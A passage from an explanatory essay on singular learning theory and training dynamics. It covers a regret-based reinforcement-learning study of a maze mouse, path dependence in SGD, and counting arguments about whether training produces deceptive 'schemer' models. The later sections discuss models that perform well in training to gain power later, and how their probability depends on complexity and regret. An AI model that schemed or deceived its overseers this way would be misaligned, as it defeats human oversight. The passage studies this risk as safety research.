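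Small differences in loss take much longer to matter. If the simple policy's loss is 0.01, the switch comes at about 7,100 observations. The earlier strategy that failed one graded case in a hundred lost its advantage after about 110 cases because that advantage was fixed. The simple policy's advantage is proportional to n⁸, so it grows while evidence against the policy accumulates.

If the two policies have the same loss, only the λ log n term separates them, and more data favour the simpler one. This is compatible with the rule that feedback can't separate U from I when they earn the same marks, because that rule compares two exact strategies, whose odds stay the same. A region of parameters also contains slightly faulty versions of its strategy, and further data rule out more of these around the strategy that needs greater precision. A million tests on which I and U tie may therefore still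 shift the posterior towards whichever is simpler.

### A mouse that heads for the corner

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extended this theory to reinforcement learning in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. They replaced the loss with regret, measured against the best possible policy, and used a Gibbs posterior, which multiplies the weight of each setting of the network's parameters by exp(−n · regret).

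The data come from the learner's own behaviour, but the posterior requires an estimate of how every other policy would do, based on the same data. Elliott and colleagues use *importance weighting*, which multiplies the regret of each recorded attempt by the probability of that attempt under the policy being judged, divided by its probability under the policy that made it. Suppose the assistant uses U 90% of the time, with a regret of 0.2, and I 10% of the time, with none. In 100 typical attempts, the average regret is 0.18. To judge a policy that uses each half the time, every U attempt gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 and every I attempt a weight of 0.5/0.1. The weighted average is 0.1, which is that policy's true average regret. The weights depend only on the policies' own probabilities, because the unknown workings of the environment cancel out.

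The method can favor a strategy that has never been tried. Suppose the assistant uses I 0.1% of the time and happens not to try it in 100 attempts. A policy that always used I could not have produced any of those attempts, so all their weights are zero and its estimated regret is zero. The posterior then favors "always I" over "always U" by about 500 million to one, even if I always fails. With enough attempts the estimate becomes accurate. By contrast, the policy gradient that Elliott and colleagues used in their experiments has no baseline, so each of those 100 attempts would strengthen U. A real learner may therefore get stuck on U for lack of trying I, while the ideal learner in the theory does not.

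Their theorem also assumes that no single attempt can earn more than the best possible average. This assumption fails if even the best strategy passes only 90% of the time, because each pass then earns more than the average. For a policy that isn't optimal, such as the simple one above, the formula needs a further condition that researchers have to check case by case.

For the experiment, Elliott and colleagues simplified the game in which Abdel Sadek and colleagues had trained a mouse to find cheese. The mouse moves around an 11-by-11 grid and gets more reward the sooner it reaches the cheese. In the main setting, the cheese was in the top-left corner in about 40% of episodes and in a random place in the rest. The researchers trained 25 copies of a network and estimated λ at several points, by making small random changes to the parameters and measuring how much the regret rose. Training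 usually went through three stages:

| Stage | Behaviour | Estimated λ, average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it lies on the way | 126.2 | 47.0 |
| 3 | Heads for the cheese | 328.7 | 85.2 |

As the theory predicts, regret stayed roughly level within each stage, and between stages it fell sharply while λ rose sharply. If training had stopped in the second stage, the mouse would have seemed to show goal misgeneralisation, although most of its episodes had rewarded it for going somewhere other than the corner.

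The mouse skipped the second stage in settings where it lost less reward for each extra step and the cheese was in a random place in at least 60% of episodes. λ also drifted down during the third stage while the behaviour hardly changed, which suggests that training continued to simplify how the network produced that behaviour.

The experiment tested only the direction of the changes. Elliott and colleagues could predict when the mouse would leave the first stage to within about 9%, but they used a formula fitted to the game's settings instead of predicting it from regret and λ. One would also expect rising complexity and falling regret from almost any learner, Bayesian or not, that picks up a crude rule first and refines it later. Elliott and colleagues say that working out how the posterior relates to gradient training is an open challenge.

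If the relation holds, it gives another reason for U to persist. Even if a grader scored I higher and the learner had tried I often, the posterior would favour U until there were enough data to outweigh the extra complexity of I. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that this is a general risk in aligning AI systems with human values, because those values include many exceptions and fine distinctions. The posterior could favour a simpler substitute even if the training data single out the right behaviour as the best. More data should eventually shift the posterior to the right behaviour, unlike when U and I tie, but this may take more training than anyone does.

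### When the order of training matters

A posterior doesn't depend on the order of the data, but each step of gradient descent depends on where the last one ended. If the order of the training data changes which strategies a network learns, training is *path-dependent* and a posterior is the wrong model for it.

Differences between runs aren't enough to show path dependence, since samples from a posterior also differ. Suppose 100 copies of the assistant train on easy problems and then hard ones, and another 100 train in the opposite order. If 30 copies in each group end up with U, training could be sampling from a posterior that gives U a probability of 0.3. If 30 copies in one group and 70 in the other end up with U, no single posterior fits both groups. The experiments by Mingard and colleagues could not have revealed this kind of order effect, because every run drew its batches at random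 from the same pool of images.

There is some evidence that training order matters. Brown and Young's agents kept preferring features of the first goal they had trained on, and Wolf and colleagues' language models did much worse when training continued from a damaged model than when it restarted. The softmax policy gradient also depends on order, and a learner that produces its own data should be especially sensitive to it. The evidence from networks comes from small mazes and small language models, though, and the size of the effect in a large model is unknown.

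In theory, SGD could sample from a Bayesian posterior. Its random batches add noise to each step, and with the right kind of noise, the share of time it spent in each region would eventually match the posterior, whatever path it had taken. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) states that the noise must be the same everywhere and equally strong in every direction. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) assumes small steps, batches much smaller than the dataset, and noise that changes slowly from one parameter setting to the next. Even under these conditions, the match holds only once the process's long-run behavior has stabilized, and most training stops long before a network could have visited every region. *From Global to Local* (2025) notes that, for algorithms designed to sample a whole posterior, existing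 guarantees commonly don't apply to the loss landscapes of neural networks.

### Counting arguments about deceptive models

These questions matter for a dispute about whether training is likely to produce deceptive AI systems. The post *counting arguments in ai safety* describes a counting argument as reasoning that if the space we draw from contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y.

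Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, considers models that perform well in training in order to gain power later, which he calls *schemers*. His basic argument has two premises:

1. Performing well in training may be a good way to gain power in general.
2. If so, a very wide variety of goals would lead a model to scheme, and therefore to perform well, while the other goals that lead to good performance are much more specific.

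He concludes that training might well produce a schemer, and he puts the probability at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is trained with standard methods, is somewhat better than humans, and understands its own training. He doesn't base this estimate on the counting argument alone, and he warns that counting arguments can go wrong by ignoring how strongly training selects against schemers.

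Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, attack the form of the argument. Their case runs as follows:

1. Far more functions fit a network's training data and fail on new data than fit both.
2. By the same reasoning, we should therefore expect trained networks to fail on new data.
3. They usually succeed, so counting possibilities is not a reliable way to predict what training will produce.

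They also reject the assumption behind the count, which is that we should treat every possibility as equally likely when we know of no reason to prefer one. And they doubt that a network has inner goals separate from its behaviour.

The results on handwritten digits support Belrose and Pope on the main point. Networks trained by SGD and samples from the posterior both got fewer than two of the 100 test images wrong on average, whereas counting all 10³⁰ possible labellings equally predicts that a network will do no better than chance. More than half of those labellings get between 47 and 53 images wrong, and only about one in 10²⁵ gets three or fewer wrong.

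But those results don't show that schemers are unlikely, because the chance of drawing a schemer from a posterior depends on the combined weight of all scheming strategies, where each strategy's weight is its share of parameter settings. Suppose each scheming strategy has one ten-thousandth of the weight of the single honest one. The chance of a schemer is then 9% if there are 1,000 scheming strategies and 91% if there are 100,000. Carlsmith's second premise would therefore matter if there were enough scheming strategies to make up for their smaller weights, and nobody has measured how many there are or how much weight each has.

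The comparison with overfitting is also limited because it relies on networks generalising well to test images that resemble the training images. A schemer would pass tests of that kind, and would differ from an honest model only when it saw a chance to gain power. Langosco and colleagues' agent that ignored the coin also did well on levels like those it had trained on. Good results on ordinary test data therefore show that training strongly favours some functions over others, but not that it favours honest goals over scheming ones.

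Singular learning theory makes the disagreement more precise. Carlsmith thinks a schemer might have a simpler goal but would need extra reasoning that could lower its performance, and he guesses that the extra reasoning matters substantially more. Suppose the schemer's λ is lower by 1 and its regret is higher by 0.001. The posterior would favour the schemer until about 9,100 observations and the honest model after that. With a regret difference of 0.01, the switch would come at about 650. If the extra reasoning does not lower performance, more training only makes the schemer more probable. A designer could therefore make schemers less likely by increasing the performance lost to extra reasoning, for example by putting models under time pressure, as Carlsmith suggests.

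If training is strongly path-dependent, neither a count nor a weighted count is enough to predict which goal a model ends up with. The result depends on which goals the model acquires early and whether small steps that each raise reward lead from an honest goal to a scheming one. Carlsmith discusses arguments about the path of training separately from arguments about the finished model. He proposes training models intensively on adversarial examples before they understand that they are in training, while a bad goal still lowers their reward. If training simply sampled from a posterior, the same examples would work as well later, so the advice to use them early depends on training being path-dependent.

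*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) puts the likelihood of deceptive alignment, its term for a similar danger, at "from very unlikely to plausible", depending on a model's inductive biases and how people use it. Inductive biases are whatever makes training favour one solution over another that fits the data equally well. This wide range is reasonable while researchers can measure those biases only in networks trained on tasks such as classifying digits or finding cheese in a maze.
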